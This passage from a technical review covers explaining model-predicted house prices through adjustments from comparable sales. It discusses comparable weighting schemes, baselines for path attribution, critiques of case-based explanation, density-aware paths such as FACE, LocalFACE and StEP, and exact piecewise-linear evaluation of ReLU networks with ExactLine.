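0.46 × $570,700 + 0.54 × $662,300 = $620,164,

which matches the $620,200 shown. The model's own prediction for the subject is $504,600, so the combined estimate is $115,600 higher. About $64,200 of this is the weighted average of the two residuals, and the other $51,400 is error in the fitted segments. Both comparables err upwards, so no pair of positive weights could bring the estimate below $570,700.

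Similarity need not be the only basis for the weights. FBCAD's *Residential Weighted Average Defined* (2019), from a tax-appraisal office in Texas, also takes account of how much adjustment each sale needed. If *D* is a sale's distance from the subject, *M* the largest acceptable distance and *P* the adjustment as a fraction of the price, the office's description amounts to a weight proportional to

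1 / [(*M*/2)² + *D*² + (2*MP*)²].

With *M* = 100, an identical house that needs no adjustment gets a weight of 1/2,500. A house at the maximum distance, or one that needs a 50% adjustment, gets a fifth of that. The (*M*/2)² term represents error that even a perfect match would have, and it prevents one very close sale from taking all the weight.

Vandell derived weights from statistical theory, choosing those that give the final estimate the smallest variance. For two unbiased estimates with standard deviations *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ and correlation *r*, the best weight on the first is

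*w*₁ = (*σ*₂² − *rσ*₁*σ*₂) / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*rσ*₁*σ*₂).

Suppose the errors of two comparables' estimates have standard deviations of $10,000 and $20,000. If the errors are independent, the optimal weights are 80% and 20%, and the combined standard deviation is about $8,900, so adding the worse comparable still improves the estimate. This is why Vandell advises that more comparables are always better if the weights are optimal, and that appraisers usually give inferior ones too little weight. It also explains his claim that the "best" comparables may not be the ones to consider first. Two good comparables with standard deviations of $10,000 and a correlation of 0.9 have a combined standard deviation of about $9,700, which is worse than pairing one of them with the independent poor one. Houses on the same street could easily have errors this correlated, since they share whatever the model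 leaves out.

Correlation can also make weights negative. In the example with $10,000 and $20,000, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the second weight to zero, and a correlation of 0.8 makes it −33%. Gau, Lai and Wang (1992), in *Optimal Comparable Selection and Weighting in Real Property Valuation*, extended the method to rule out negative weights. In an explanation, a reader can follow a weight of 54% for the more similar house, but subtracting a third of the other house's estimate would be hard to justify. Fannie Mae's *Valuation Analysis and Reconciliation* (2025) applies a similar standard to appraisers who combine the sales approach with other valuation methods, allowing a weighted average only if they explain it.

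The larger problem is the assumption that the adjusted prices are unbiased. In Vandell's worked example, the estimate falls from $256,000 with one comparable to $244,000 with three and $233,000 with ten. The ten include a two-bedroom house, although the subject has four bedrooms. Kummerow puts the probability of nine additions in a row lowering the estimate by chance at about 1 in 500. That calculation assumes the comparables are independent, but they aren't, because they share the same adjustment rates. Still, we would expect a steady drift if those rates were biased, and the model that produced them had only four attributes and left out location.

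Green (1994), in *Optimal Comparable Weighting and Selection*, found that Vandell's method beats Gau and colleagues' under the standard assumptions of regression, but that either may be better when those assumptions fail. *A Note on the Optimal Selection and Weighting of Comparable Properties* objects to both methods because appraisers typically have very few comparables. Kummerow thinks a small number is usually right anyway. Extra sales help average out the random error in prices, but each one tends to be less similar and so harder to adjust.

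### Real examples and blank baselines

Path attribution methods such as integrated gradients also need a starting point, called the *baseline*. It is often an artificial blank input. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a black image for image classifiers and a vector of zeros for text models.

The baseline changes the division of credit even when the subject and the model stay the same. In the invented model 40 × area × grade, the subject has an area of 3 and a grade of 7. Integrated gradients assigns 420 to each attribute when the baseline is zero for both. When the baseline is the comparable with an area of 2 and a grade of 5, it assigns 240 to area and 200 to grade. When the baseline is one with an area of 3 and a grade of 5, it assigns 0 to area and 240 to grade. All three are correct, because each explains how the subject's prediction differs from that of its own baseline.

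A blank starting example makes little sense for tabular data like this, since houses with no floor area aren't sold and don't appear in the model's training data. A comparable gives the reader a difference between two real houses and a known price to check against. But any attribute the two houses share gets an adjustment of $0, no matter how strongly it affects the price. Both comparables on the published screen are 106 years old and have a grade of 7, like the subject, so the adjustments for age and grade are $0. A reader who wants to know how age affects the price needs a comparable of a different age, even if it is less similar overall.

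### The case against case-based explanation

Dodge (2022), in *Position: The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, argues on four grounds that it is generally a bad idea to explain a model's decision by pointing to similar cases. Dodge criticizes explanations that retrieve a case and report its outcome, such as telling an insurance customer about a similar driver who had an accident. Dodge explicitly excludes explanations that change the input and rerun the model, so the criticism applies only partly to stepwise adjustment.

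People seem to dislike case-based explanations. Dodge cites two studies that each compared four styles of explanation, and the case-based style did worst in both. In one, on predictions of reoffending, a participant objected that 22 identical defendants, of whom barely half had reoffended, were too few to justify a decision. In the other, case-based explanations consistently did worse than those describing how a change to an attribute would change the decision. A trace consists largely of such descriptions, which is encouraging, but these studies measured whether decisions about people seemed fair, so their results may not apply to valuing a house. Dodge also cites a study in which examples persuaded people to follow advice even when it was wrong. Adding adjustments does not obviously fix this, and a detailed grid could be even more persuasive.

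Dodge also argues that the link between the example and the new case is weak because it rests on distance, and the same distance can matter a great deal in one region of the data and not at all in another. Stepwise adjustment addresses this problem well by running the model along the way instead of assuming that nearby cases have similar values. However, it can't account for attributes missing from the data, which can make two very different houses look identical.

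The third complaint is that examples are weak evidence for a strong claim, and that stronger kinds of explanation exist. In Dodge's reoffending study, the explanation contradicted the decision for 16% of the test cases, because fewer than half of the people with identical attributes had the outcome that matched the decision. Dodge considers such explanations sound only for models that make predictions by looking up neighbours. Exact adjustments describe only the model, but they are sound for any model because each one is a real change in its output, and any difference between a comparable's known outcome and the model's prediction for it appears as a residual.

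Stepwise adjustment does not address the last complaint, that the method is restrictive, because it still requires access to real records and permission to show them. People may also be identifiable even after their names are removed. These are small problems where house sales are public, but serious ones for salaries, which Zhang and colleagues also study. An invented comparable would protect privacy, but it would have no known outcome, so it would be another artificial baseline.

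## Choosing intermediate inputs that are realistic

The comparable and the subject are both real cases, but the intermediate inputs can be unlike anything in the data. Suppose the comparable is a 900-square-foot house with one bathroom, and the subject has 2,700 square feet and three bathrooms. Changing the bathrooms first creates a 900-square-foot house with three bathrooms, while changing the area first creates a 2,700-square-foot house with one. The training data may include neither kind of house, and nobody has checked the prices the model predicts for them.

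This error doesn't show up in the total. Suppose the model prices the comparable at $300,000 and the subject at $520,000, and that wherever it has plenty of data it adds $100 per square foot and $20,000 per bathroom. We would expect the bathrooms to add $40,000 and the area $180,000. But if the model happens to price the tiny three-bathroom house at $250,000, the trace shows −$50,000 for bathrooms and +$270,000 for area. The steps still sum to $220,000 because the intermediate price cancels out.

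The trace is still faithful, since −$50,000 is a real change in the model's output, but a reader will probably conclude that the model lowers its price for extra bathrooms, which is false for every house it is likely to price. *Simple Steps to Success* (Hamer, Perello and colleagues, 2023) describes the choice between explaining the model and explaining the data as highly debated, and cites work showing that explanations which ignore the data are open to manipulation. Unrealistic intermediate inputs may help an auditor learn that the model misprices odd houses, but inputs that resemble ordinary houses are more useful to an owner who wants to know why one ordinary house got its price.

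Zhang and colleagues use a fitting objective that does not penalize unrealistic intermediate inputs. They suggest that generative models, which learn how attributes occur together, could produce more plausible ones.

There are several ways to detect an intermediate input that is unlike the data. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) uses the distance to the nearest examples of the desired class, and warns that a short move across a decision boundary may end where such examples are scarce. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends paths along which the model's *epistemic* uncertainty, the kind that comes from having too little data, is low throughout. Most of the methods below use an estimate of the data's *density*, which is higher where examples are more common.

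### FACE

The best-known method for finding realistic paths comes from work on *recourse*, which is advice on what a person could change to get a different decision from a model. In *FACE* (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations), Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) argue that the nearest accepted point is often bad advice. It may lie in a region with no precedents, where classifiers tend to be less reliable, or it may lie among many real cases but be separated from the person's starting point by a gap in the data. They prefer a more distant point if a continuous stretch of real cases leads there.

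FACE therefore measures a path by its length weighted by how empty the surroundings are. If *γ*(*t*) is the position at time *t* and *p* is the density, the weighted length is

∫ *w*(*p*(*γ*(*t*))) × |*γ*′(*t*)| d*t*,

where *w* is a function that gets larger as density falls. Poyiadzi and colleagues use *w*(*p*) = −log *p* in their experiments. A density of 0.37 then multiplies the length by about 1, and a density of 0.05 multiplies it by 3, so the best path will make a detour round an empty region if the detour is short enough.

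Searching over every possible curve would be hard, so FACE searches a graph. Each training example is a vertex, and an edge joins two examples if they are close enough and the change between them is allowed. A user can rule out edges on which a person gets younger, for instance, or changes job. The weight of the edge between examples *i* and *j* is

*w*(*p̂*((*x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ)/2)) × ‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖,

which is the straight-line distance times the penalty at the midpoint. The estimate *p̂* comes from placing a small bump over each training example and adding up the bumps, a technique called kernel density estimation.

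Two other versions skip the density estimate and use the distances between examples to estimate how empty a region is. In the version that joins each example to its *k* nearest neighbours, an edge of length *d* has the weight *w*(*r*/*d*) × *d*, where *r* depends on *k*, the number of examples and the number of attributes. With *w* = −log, the weight becomes *d* × log(*d*/*r*), which grows faster than *d*. If *r* is 0.1, one edge of length 1 has a weight of 2.30, but two edges of length 0.5 have a total weight of 1.61. The formula therefore favours paths made of many short edges, which are available only where examples are common.

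FACE then looks for the path with the lowest total weight from the person to any example that the model accepts with enough confidence and that has enough density around it. It uses Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for shortest paths. The algorithm records the lowest total weight found so far for each vertex, beginning with 0 at the start. It repeatedly takes the unfinished vertex with the lowest total, marks it as finished, and checks whether going through it lowers the total for any neighbour. The algorithm requires that no weight be negative, so when the weights use −log, the density estimate must never exceed 1.

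For a graph with *V* vertices and *E* edges, one search takes time proportional to *E* + *V* log *V*. Memory can be a bigger obstacle. Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza (2025), in *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning*, calculate that a graph of 100,000 examples would take up nearly 80 gigabytes, but that figure assumes a weight for every pair. If each example has only 50 neighbours, the graph has about 5 million weights, which fit into 40 megabytes.

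Poyiadzi and colleagues demonstrate the method on handwritten digits. They link each image in the dataset to its 50 nearest neighbours, then search for a route from each of two zeros to an eight. Each route passes through other zeros whose shapes change gradually until it reaches an eight. Every image on a route is a digit that somebody wrote, so the classifier never receives an artificial blend of images.

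The evidence in the paper is thin, though. Apart from the digits, it consists of a two-dimensional toy data set, on which the results depended heavily on the settings. FACE found no counterfactual with two neighbours and a distance limit of 0.25, a good one with four neighbours and a limit of 0.35, and a bad one with ten neighbours and a limit of 0.80.

### Fixing both ends

Recourse starts from the person and may end at any point the model accepts, whereas a trace has to run from one particular comparable to one particular subject. The fixed destination makes the search simpler, but it also makes empty regions harder to deal with. A recourse method that reaches one can switch to a different accepted point, while a trace still has to get to the subject.

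Recourse and explanation have different reasons for preferring one route over another. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) treats recourse as a sequence of one-attribute actions whose cost to the user depends on their order. In its smallest example, two attributes each rise from 1 to 2. The first costs 1 per unit, and the second costs 0.5 per unit plus the current level of the first. Starting with the first attribute costs 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, while starting with the second costs 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. But nobody has to carry out the steps of a house-price explanation, so a trace may make a house younger or move it across town. The only concern is whether the model's outputs along the way deserve attention.

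We can adapt FACE with one change, making the subject the only allowed destination. The small invented graph below contains the two houses from the start of this section and three other real houses.

| | Comparable | House P | House Q | House R | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area (sq ft) | 900 | 1,350 | 2,250 | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| Bathrooms | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Miles to downtown | 5 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

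We standardise the attributes with the same invented standard deviations as before (900 square feet, 0.8 bathrooms and 5 miles), measure straight-line distances, and join houses no more than 2.1 apart. The densities are also invented.

| Edge | Length | Density at midpoint | Penalty | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable to P | 1.13 | 0.37 | 1 | 1.13 |
| Comparable to R | 1.00 | 0.14 | 2 | 2.00 |
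| P to R | 1.13 | 0.14 | 2 | 2.26 |
| P to Q | 2.00 | 0.37 | 1 | 2.00 |
| R to Q | 1.98 | 0.05 | 3 | 5.94 |
| Q to subject | 0.89 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.89 |

Dijkstra's algorithm starts at the comparable and finds P at a weighted distance of 1.13 and R at 2.00. It processes P first, which puts Q at 3.13. It then processes R, but reaching Q through R would give 7.94, so Q stays at 3.13. Processing Q puts the subject at 4.02, and the search ends. The route through R is shorter in unweighted distance, at 3.87 against 4.02, but its weighted distance is 8.83 because large houses with one bathroom are rare.

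With several comparables, we can run the search once from the subject. The edges work in both directions, so this finds the route with the lowest total edge weight between the subject and each comparable.

The drawback of this realism is that every hop changes all three attributes at once. Suppose the model also subtracts $10,000 for each mile from downtown. The hops then change the predicted price by +$15,000, +$170,000 and +$35,000. These add up to the correct $220,000, but they don't show the reader that area accounts for $180,000 and bathrooms for $40,000. The first hop is small only because House P is four miles further out, even though the comparable and the subject are equally far from downtown.

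We could split each hop into one-attribute steps, which Zhang and colleagues also want for readability. Some stops would no longer be real houses, but none would be far from one. Three of the nine steps would change the distance from downtown, and their effects (−$40,000, +$60,000 and −$20,000) would cancel out. FACE could avoid such reversals by allowing only edges on which every attribute moves towards its final value, but this would remove most of the graph. In the example, no route would remain, because P and Q are both at the wrong distance from downtown.

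A compromise is to search a grid of invented houses instead of real ones. We keep the distance at 5 miles, allow areas of 900, 1,800 and 2,700 square feet and one, two or three bathrooms, and estimate the density at each of the nine combinations. One possible route raises the area to 1,800, adds a bathroom, raises the area to 2,700 and adds the last bathroom. Each step changes one attribute, and the adjustments are +$90,000, +$20,000, +$90,000 and +$20,000. The least common intermediate house is probably the one with 1,800 square feet and one bathroom, but such houses exist, and House R is an example. Three levels for each of the six attributes in Zhang and colleagues' house data would make 729 combinations, which is still a small graph. But the extra steps make the table longer, and the route may be unrealistic if the density estimate is poor.

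### LocalFACE

Small, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse*, criticise FACE for needing the whole training set, which may contain private records, and for leaving out people who are far from everyone else. Their method, LocalFACE, first searches for a counterfactual, then builds a small graph between the person and that counterfactual, and then finds the shortest weighted path through the graph. They note that the search is unnecessary if the counterfactual is already known. LocalFACE can therefore be used without its first stage when both endpoints are fixed.

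To build the graph, LocalFACE looks at the nearest neighbours of the current point and picks the one with the highest value of

[(1 + cos *θ*)/2] × average density along the hop,

where *θ* is the angle between the hop and the direction of the destination. A hop straight towards the destination keeps its full density score, a sideways hop keeps half, and a hop directly away scores zero. The process repeats until it reaches the destination. Averaging the density at several points along the line is an improvement on FACE, whose single midpoint could happen to fall in a small cluster between two empty stretches.

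Small and colleagues offer two rules for weighting the edges. The strict rule allows an edge only if density stays above a threshold along the whole line, and uses the edge's length as its weight. The looser rule requires only the average density to exceed the threshold, and multiplies the length by that average. This second formula looks like a mistake, because the algorithm minimises total weight and so would favour the lower-density edge when two are equally long. A penalty that rises as density falls, like the one in FACE, would avoid this problem.

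LocalFACE was tested on a random forest that predicts whether patients are ready to leave intensive care. It found a path for all 2,806 patients in the test set, in 0.453 seconds on average. For the three patients described in detail, it needed between 1.27% and 5.18% of the training data. One of them had a fever and was on a ventilator. Along the path, the patient's temperature and serum bicarbonate fell and the ventilation ended, which makes clinical sense.

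Another path starts from a patient whom the model classified as not ready, although doctors had discharged the patient successfully. On the way to a "ready" prediction, the patient comes off the ventilator, goes back on briefly at the sixth step, and then comes off again. Small and colleagues point out that this does happen in hospitals. But if the path were used to explain the difference between two patients, the explanation would list both a positive and a negative adjustment for the same attribute, as the hops through P and Q do for distance from downtown.

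Fixing both ends of the path also brings back the problem of isolated cases. If the subject is a very unusual house, the last part of any path to it has to go through sparse data. Unusual houses are also the least likely to have a close comparable, so they need long traces more often than other houses do. The most honest option may be to mark the steps through sparse data as unreliable.

### Planning a path without real examples

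Valero-Leal and colleagues use the training data only to learn a density *p*, and let the intermediate inputs lie anywhere in the input space. They borrow path planning from robotics, which finds a route around obstacles, and treat regions of low density as the obstacles. A path is a chain of straight lines with a chosen number of bends. Its penalty is the integral of −log *p* along the whole chain, the same quantity that FACE approximates.

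A genetic algorithm searches for the best chain. Each candidate is a list of numbers giving the positions of the bends and the final counterfactual. For up to 1,000 generations, the algorithm keeps 100 candidates, combines and mutates them, and favours those with low objective values. For a trace, we would drop the final counterfactual from the list because the subject takes its place. With six attributes and one bend, that leaves 6 numbers to optimise instead of 12.

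Valero-Leal and colleagues estimate density in two ways. One is a *normalizing flow*, a neural network that reshapes a simple bell curve into the distribution of the data. The other is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which attributes depend directly on which others, with a probability rule for each attribute. The Bayesian network is easier to inspect. For houses, it might contain an arrow from area to bathrooms, and we could see from the rule for bathrooms that three are very unlikely in 900 square feet. But it may fit the data less well. On environmental data for 3,142 US counties, its average log-likelihood was −137.89, against −98.93 for the flow (higher is better).

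They compared these methods with FACE on 15 synthetic data sets, with 5,400 counterfactuals per method. With the flow, path planning found paths that scored significantly better than FACE's, even when FACE had access to the true density. With the Bayesian network, the overall difference from FACE was not statistically significant, though path planning did better when the penalty for sparse regions was mild and worse when it was severe. The comparison somewhat favours path planning because each FACE graph contained only 1,000 examples, and a method that can place intermediate points anywhere should do better than one that must choose them from those examples.

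The most useful result for stepwise explanation is that one bend was usually enough. A straight line did best under the mildest penalty, while the version with the flow needed two bends under severe penalties. So a realistic path may need only one or two stops to avoid the empty regions. However, these paths were free to choose a convenient endpoint, and a path with two fixed ends may need more. The stops also may not be meaningful cases. The method treats attributes as continuous, so a planned stop could have 1.83 bathrooms, and rounding it to 2 moves the stop off the optimal path.

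### StEP

StEP (Stepwise Explainable Paths), the method in *Simple Steps to Success*, doesn't look for a complete path at all. It gives a person a direction, waits for them to make some changes, and then calculates a new direction from wherever they have ended up. It first divides the training data into clusters. For a person at *x*, the direction towards cluster *c* is

*d* = Σ *α*(‖*x*′ − *x*‖) × (*x*′ − *x*), summed over the accepted examples *x*′ in the cluster.

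Each accepted example pulls the person towards itself with a strength set by the function *α*, which normally gives nearer examples more weight. Suppose the person is at (0, 0), the accepted examples are at (1, 0) and (0, 2), and *α* is 1 divided by the squared distance. The first example contributes (1, 0) and the second contributes (0, 0.5), so the direction is (1, 0.5), which points between the two examples, where there may be no data. Hamer and colleagues use clusters for this reason. If the two examples are in different clusters, the person gets two directions to choose from, each leading to real cases.

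They justify the formula with six axioms:

- **Shift invariance.** Moving the person, the data and the model by the same amount leaves the direction unchanged.
- **Rotation and reflection faithfulness.** Rotating or reflecting everything rotates or reflects the direction in the same way.
- **Continuity.** Small changes in the data cause only small changes in the direction.
- **Data manifold symmetry.** Two models that agree on every example in the data give the same direction.
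- **Negative classification indifference.** Removing a rejected example has no effect.
- **Positive classification monotonicity.** Adding an accepted example with a higher value of some attribute never reduces the recommended change in that attribute.

The theorem shows that a direction satisfies all six axioms if and only if it has the form above. The proof starts with a single accepted example. Shifting and rotating can turn any pair of points into any other pair the same distance apart, so the direction must point along the line to the example, with a strength that depends only on distance. The proof then adds examples one at a time. The rotation and monotonicity axioms together imply that each new example can change the direction only along the line towards that example, so the examples' contributions add up.

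The argument relies heavily on the rotation axiom, which is hard to defend for a table of attributes. Rotating the data mixes attributes such as bathrooms and miles, and it isn't clear why an explanation should respect such mixtures. The axioms also don't make units irrelevant, although Hamer and colleagues say they do. Measuring one attribute in smaller units stretches the data along one axis, which is not a rotation, and changes which examples are near. They acknowledge elsewhere that StEP depends on how we measure distance.

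In their experiments, StEP reached an accepted point more often than FACE, but not always at a reasonable distance. These are the results for logistic regression on two credit data sets, with distances in scaled units:

| | StEP | FACE |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Card Default: success rate | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Credit Card Default: distance from start to end | 7.06 | 4.46 |
| Credit Card Default: length of path | 7.23 | 5.61 |
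| Credit Card Default: number of steps | 7.42 | 2.18 |
| Give Me Some Credit: success rate | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Give Me Some Credit: distance from start to end | 15.32 | 2.97 |

The average distances include only successful paths. On Credit Card Default, FACE's shorter average therefore excludes nearly half of the people, probably those who had furthest to go. FACE's low success rate there also depends on the distance limit, which Hamer and colleagues set to 3 because a limit of 1, equal to StEP's step size, produced very few paths. On Give Me Some Credit, both methods succeeded equally often, and FACE's endpoints were about five times closer.

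It is less clear whether StEP's intermediate inputs are realistic. None of the measures in the comparison reflects how dense the data is around them. On Credit Card Default, StEP's paths were on average only about 2% longer than the straight line between their ends, compared with about 26% for FACE, so StEP's paths can't have detoured much. Hamer and colleagues also found that StEP scored well on most measures when they assigned examples to clusters at random. Random clusters can't separate regions of the data, so these measures probably wouldn't show whether proper clusters keep the intermediate inputs realistic.

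StEP is of little use for a trace. If the subject is the only allowed destination, the sum contains a single term, and the direction always points straight at the subject. The path is therefore a straight line from comparable to subject, even if there is little or no data between them. Zhang and colleagues describe StEP as technically similar to their own approach because both produce a sequence of counterfactuals, but StEP gets its realism from having many possible destinations.

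### Attribution paths that follow the data

Path attribution methods have always used two fixed endpoints, so they transfer more directly. Most of the curved alternatives to integrated gradients that *FRInGe* (2026) reviews choose the path based on the model rather than the data. Guided integrated gradients, for example, first changes the attributes to which the output is least sensitive. Sarpong and Commey note that this preserves completeness but not symmetry.

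Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, warn that such a path can stray towards *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes that fool a model. They follow the data instead. They train a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers (its *latent code*) and a decoder *g* turns the code back into an image. A path *z*(*t*) between two codes then gives a sequence of images *g*(*z*(*t*)), and they choose the path that minimises

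∫ ‖d*g*(*z*(*t*))/d*t*‖ d*t*,

the total amount by which the decoded image changes. Shortest paths of this kind are called *geodesics*. The attributions come from the usual integral of slope times movement, taken along the decoded images. Zaher and colleagues report clearer attribution maps that are also harder to manipulate.

The formula keeps every stop among images that the decoder can produce, but it doesn't penalise rare ones, so a geodesic can still cross a sparse region if that is the shortest way. The decoder's versions of the two ends also differ slightly from the originals, so completeness holds only for the reconstructed images. Zaher and colleagues deal with this by training the classifier on reconstructions too, which isn't possible when the task is to explain an existing model. For example, a decoder might return the subject as a house of 2,640 square feet, and the trace would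 need one more step to reach the real one.

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, also use geodesics, but they define length by how much the model's output changes, so their paths avoid steep regions of the model. For problems with few attributes, they sample points, join near neighbours and find the shortest route between the two ends. This is the adapted FACE graph with different edge weights. They suggest a few thousand points are enough if the input space is small. Replacing their weights with density penalties would make the paths follow the data.

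Their reason for avoiding steep regions doesn't suit house prices. They want attributions that never cancel, meaning that the absolute values add up to the absolute change in output, and they state that a path achieves this if and only if it is a geodesic. This can't be true for every model. In the earlier additive example of linear adjustment, every path adds $30,000 for floor area and subtracts $20,000 for age, so no path could meet the condition. The attributions should partly cancel in this case, because the subject is both larger and older.

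Kavak and Wachinger's tests leave it doubtful whether keeping the path close to real data improves attributions, but a reader of a pixel map never sees the images along the path. A stepwise explanation shows its intermediate inputs, so an absurd one could harm the reader's understanding even if it barely affects the final attributions.

### Image sequences from generative models

Image researchers show the intermediate pictures as they gradually turn one picture into another that the classifier labels differently, for example a cat into a dog. The simplest method encodes the picture as a latent code *z*, then repeatedly moves *z* a small distance in the direction that most increases the classifier's score for "dog", decoding a new picture each time. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach and related ones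 through several earlier papers, including one from 2020 that trained a generator to exaggerate the changes and one from 2021 that altered a few separate visual features.

The decoder often produces unrealistic pictures, even though it is meant to prevent them. Zaher and colleagues show faces with unnatural stretching and a leaf with a spike that no real leaf has. Other pictures look realistic and still resemble the original class, but the classifier has changed its answer. In those cases the method has found an adversarial example among the realistic images, so a stop can be close to the data without being meaningful.

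Their own method begins with both ends fixed. It takes the input picture and any real picture of the target class, joins their latent codes with a straight line, and places a series of stops along it. It then moves the stops to minimise

½ Σ (*w*ₖ/*δt*) × ‖*h*ₖ(next picture) − *h*ₖ(this picture)‖²,

summed over all consecutive pairs of pictures and several layers *k* of a separate vision network, where *h*ₖ is the layer's response, *w*ₖ adjusts for the layer's size and *δt* is the spacing of the stops. The squares make one large jump more expensive than several small ones. The vision network is a *robust* one, which its makers trained to resist adversarial changes, so its responses correspond better to what people see.

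Only the second phase is about recourse. It stops holding the far end fixed and moves it back towards the input as long as the classifier still gives the target label. A stepwise explanation would stop after the first phase, with the comparable at one end and the subject at the other.

Zaher and colleagues illustrate the first phase with four sequences between the same kinds of endpoints. A straight line through latent space produces warped animals of no clear species. Minimising differences between pixels produces blends of the two pictures, and using an ordinary vision network produces fading and sudden changes of class. The robust network produces a smooth sequence. The numerical results mostly concern the final picture after the second phase. On animal photographs, a robust measure of distance from real images was 9.1 for their method and 28.3 for the best alternative (lower is better).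 These results are strong, but they provide little evidence about the intermediate pictures, for which the main evidence is the pictures themselves. The method also takes a lot of computing time, with about 140 hours on a high-end graphics processor to train each generator built from scratch.

A generative model for a table of attributes would take much less compute to train, but it would reproduce the gaps in its data. Hamer and colleagues tested C-CHVAE, a recourse method that searches the latent space of an autoencoder for tabular data. It succeeded for nearly everyone in most tests, but for only 6% of people on the Give Me Some Credit dataset with logistic regression. They trace the failure to age, which the method holds fixed. Only 8% of the accepted training examples were 59 or younger, so the autoencoder's training data included few confident acceptances at most applicants' ages. A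 house-price trace that relied on such a model would have the same difficulty with any combination of attributes that is rare among houses sold.

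## Following the model's function along the route

The most reliable way to get the value at a stop is to run the model on it. A trace that changes six attributes one at a time passes through seven inputs, counting the comparable and the subject, so it takes seven runs. An attribute that both houses share needs no step or run. Each extra comparable adds at most six runs, because every trace ends at the same subject. Running the model at every stop takes very little computation for most models, and it makes every adjustment an exact change in the model's output.

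Zhang and colleagues take their adjustments from fitted segments rather than from runs of the model, which adds avoidable error. Their $600,000 comparable differs from the subject in three attributes, so four runs of the model would give the exact adjustments. The fit is still useful for choosing the stops, but the interface could run the model on each stop and show the model's actual predictions.

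None of this covers the houses between two stops. If a step of 300 square feet adds $30,000, the model might add nothing for the first 250 and everything for the last 50, though a reader will probably assume that 150 square feet would add $15,000. The price could even rise and fall back within a step whose adjustment is $0. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a similar problem in a network that issues collision-avoidance instructions to aircraft. When they varied the distance of an approaching plane, a plot from evenly spaced samples showed an unbroken stretch of "weak left" instructions, missing a region of "strong left" that fell between the samples.

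### Exact values for ReLU networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur found that region with ExactLine, an algorithm that computes a network's output at every point on a straight line. It applies to networks built from *rectified linear units* (ReLUs) and similar parts. Each ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network computes a function made of linear pieces, which can bend only where some unit's sum passes through zero.

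The algorithm takes the layers in order:

1. Along a straight line, the sum in each first-layer unit changes at a constant rate. If it is *a* at the start and *b* at the end, it reaches zero at the fraction *a*/(*a* − *b*) of the way.
2. The algorithm keeps the fractions between 0 and 1, sorts them, and splits the line at each one.
3. Within each segment no first-layer unit switches on or off, so the layer's outputs also move along a straight line. The algorithm can therefore treat the next layer in the same way, one segment at a time.
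4. After the last layer, straight lines between the outputs at the split points give the network's exact output everywhere on the route.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a tiny network that takes a person's age and income, in thousands of dollars, and returns a loan-approval score and a premium:

score = ReLU(−1.7 × age + income + 3)

premium = ReLU(2 × age − 1.3 × income + 3).

The line runs from a 20-year-old who earns $30,000 to a 30-year-old who earns $50,000. The sum for the score goes from −1 to 2, so it crosses zero a third of the way along. The sum for the premium goes from 4 to −2 and crosses zero two thirds of the way along.

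| Fraction of the way | Age | Income ($ thousand) | Sums before ReLU | Score and premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | −1, 4 | 0, 4 |
| 1/3 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| 2/3 | 26.7 | 43.3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 2, −2 | 2, 0 |

Comparing only the endpoints shows that the score rises by 2 and the premium falls by 4, but not that the score stays at zero for the first third of the route or that the premium reaches zero before the last third.

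Suppose we add a second-layer unit that computes ReLU(score − premium). At the four points in the table, score − premium is −4, −2, 1 and 2, so it must cross zero in the middle segment. It rises from −2 to 1 there, so the crossing is two thirds of the way through that segment, or 5/9 of the way along the whole line. This crossing splits the middle segment in two, so the line now has four segments instead of three.

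A stepwise trace would use ExactLine once for each straight step. If the first step changes the person's age to 30 and leaves their income at $30,000, the score stays at 0. Raising the income to $50,000 then adds 2, but the whole increase comes after the income passes $48,000. A table that showed only "+2 for $20,000" would be correct but would mislead a reader who wanted to know the score at $40,000.

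### How many segments there are

In a network with *l* layers of *d* units each, the first layer can cut the line into at most *d* + 1 segments, and each later layer can cut every existing segment into at most *d* + 1 pieces. The total is therefore at most (*d* + 1)ˡ, which Sotoudeh and Thakur write as O(*d*ˡ). Two layers of 50 units could produce up to 2,601 segments.

The number of pieces along a line can grow exponentially with depth. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes a network with one input and four units per layer in which each layer multiplies the number of pieces by four. Ten such layers have 40 units but divide the interval from 0 to 1 into more than a million pieces. The number grows much more slowly in ordinary networks. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) shows that in a randomly initialised network the average number of pieces along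 a fixed line grows only in proportion to the number of units. It suggests that this continues during training as long as the slopes and constants stay well behaved.

The number of segments also depends on how the network was trained. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist adversarial changes had up to five times fewer segments for the same change in input. Exact traces through such networks could therefore be shorter.

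ExactLine is fast enough for models much larger than one that prices houses from six attributes. In *SyReNN*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) timed it on 100 lines for each of three image classifiers, which took 20.8, 183.3 and 615.5 seconds, or an average of 0.2 to 6.2 seconds per line. Very large image networks took over an hour, mainly because of layers that pass on only the largest value in each group. The results are exact apart from rounding, which can slightly misplace a split point. Using exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers would remove that error but take more time.

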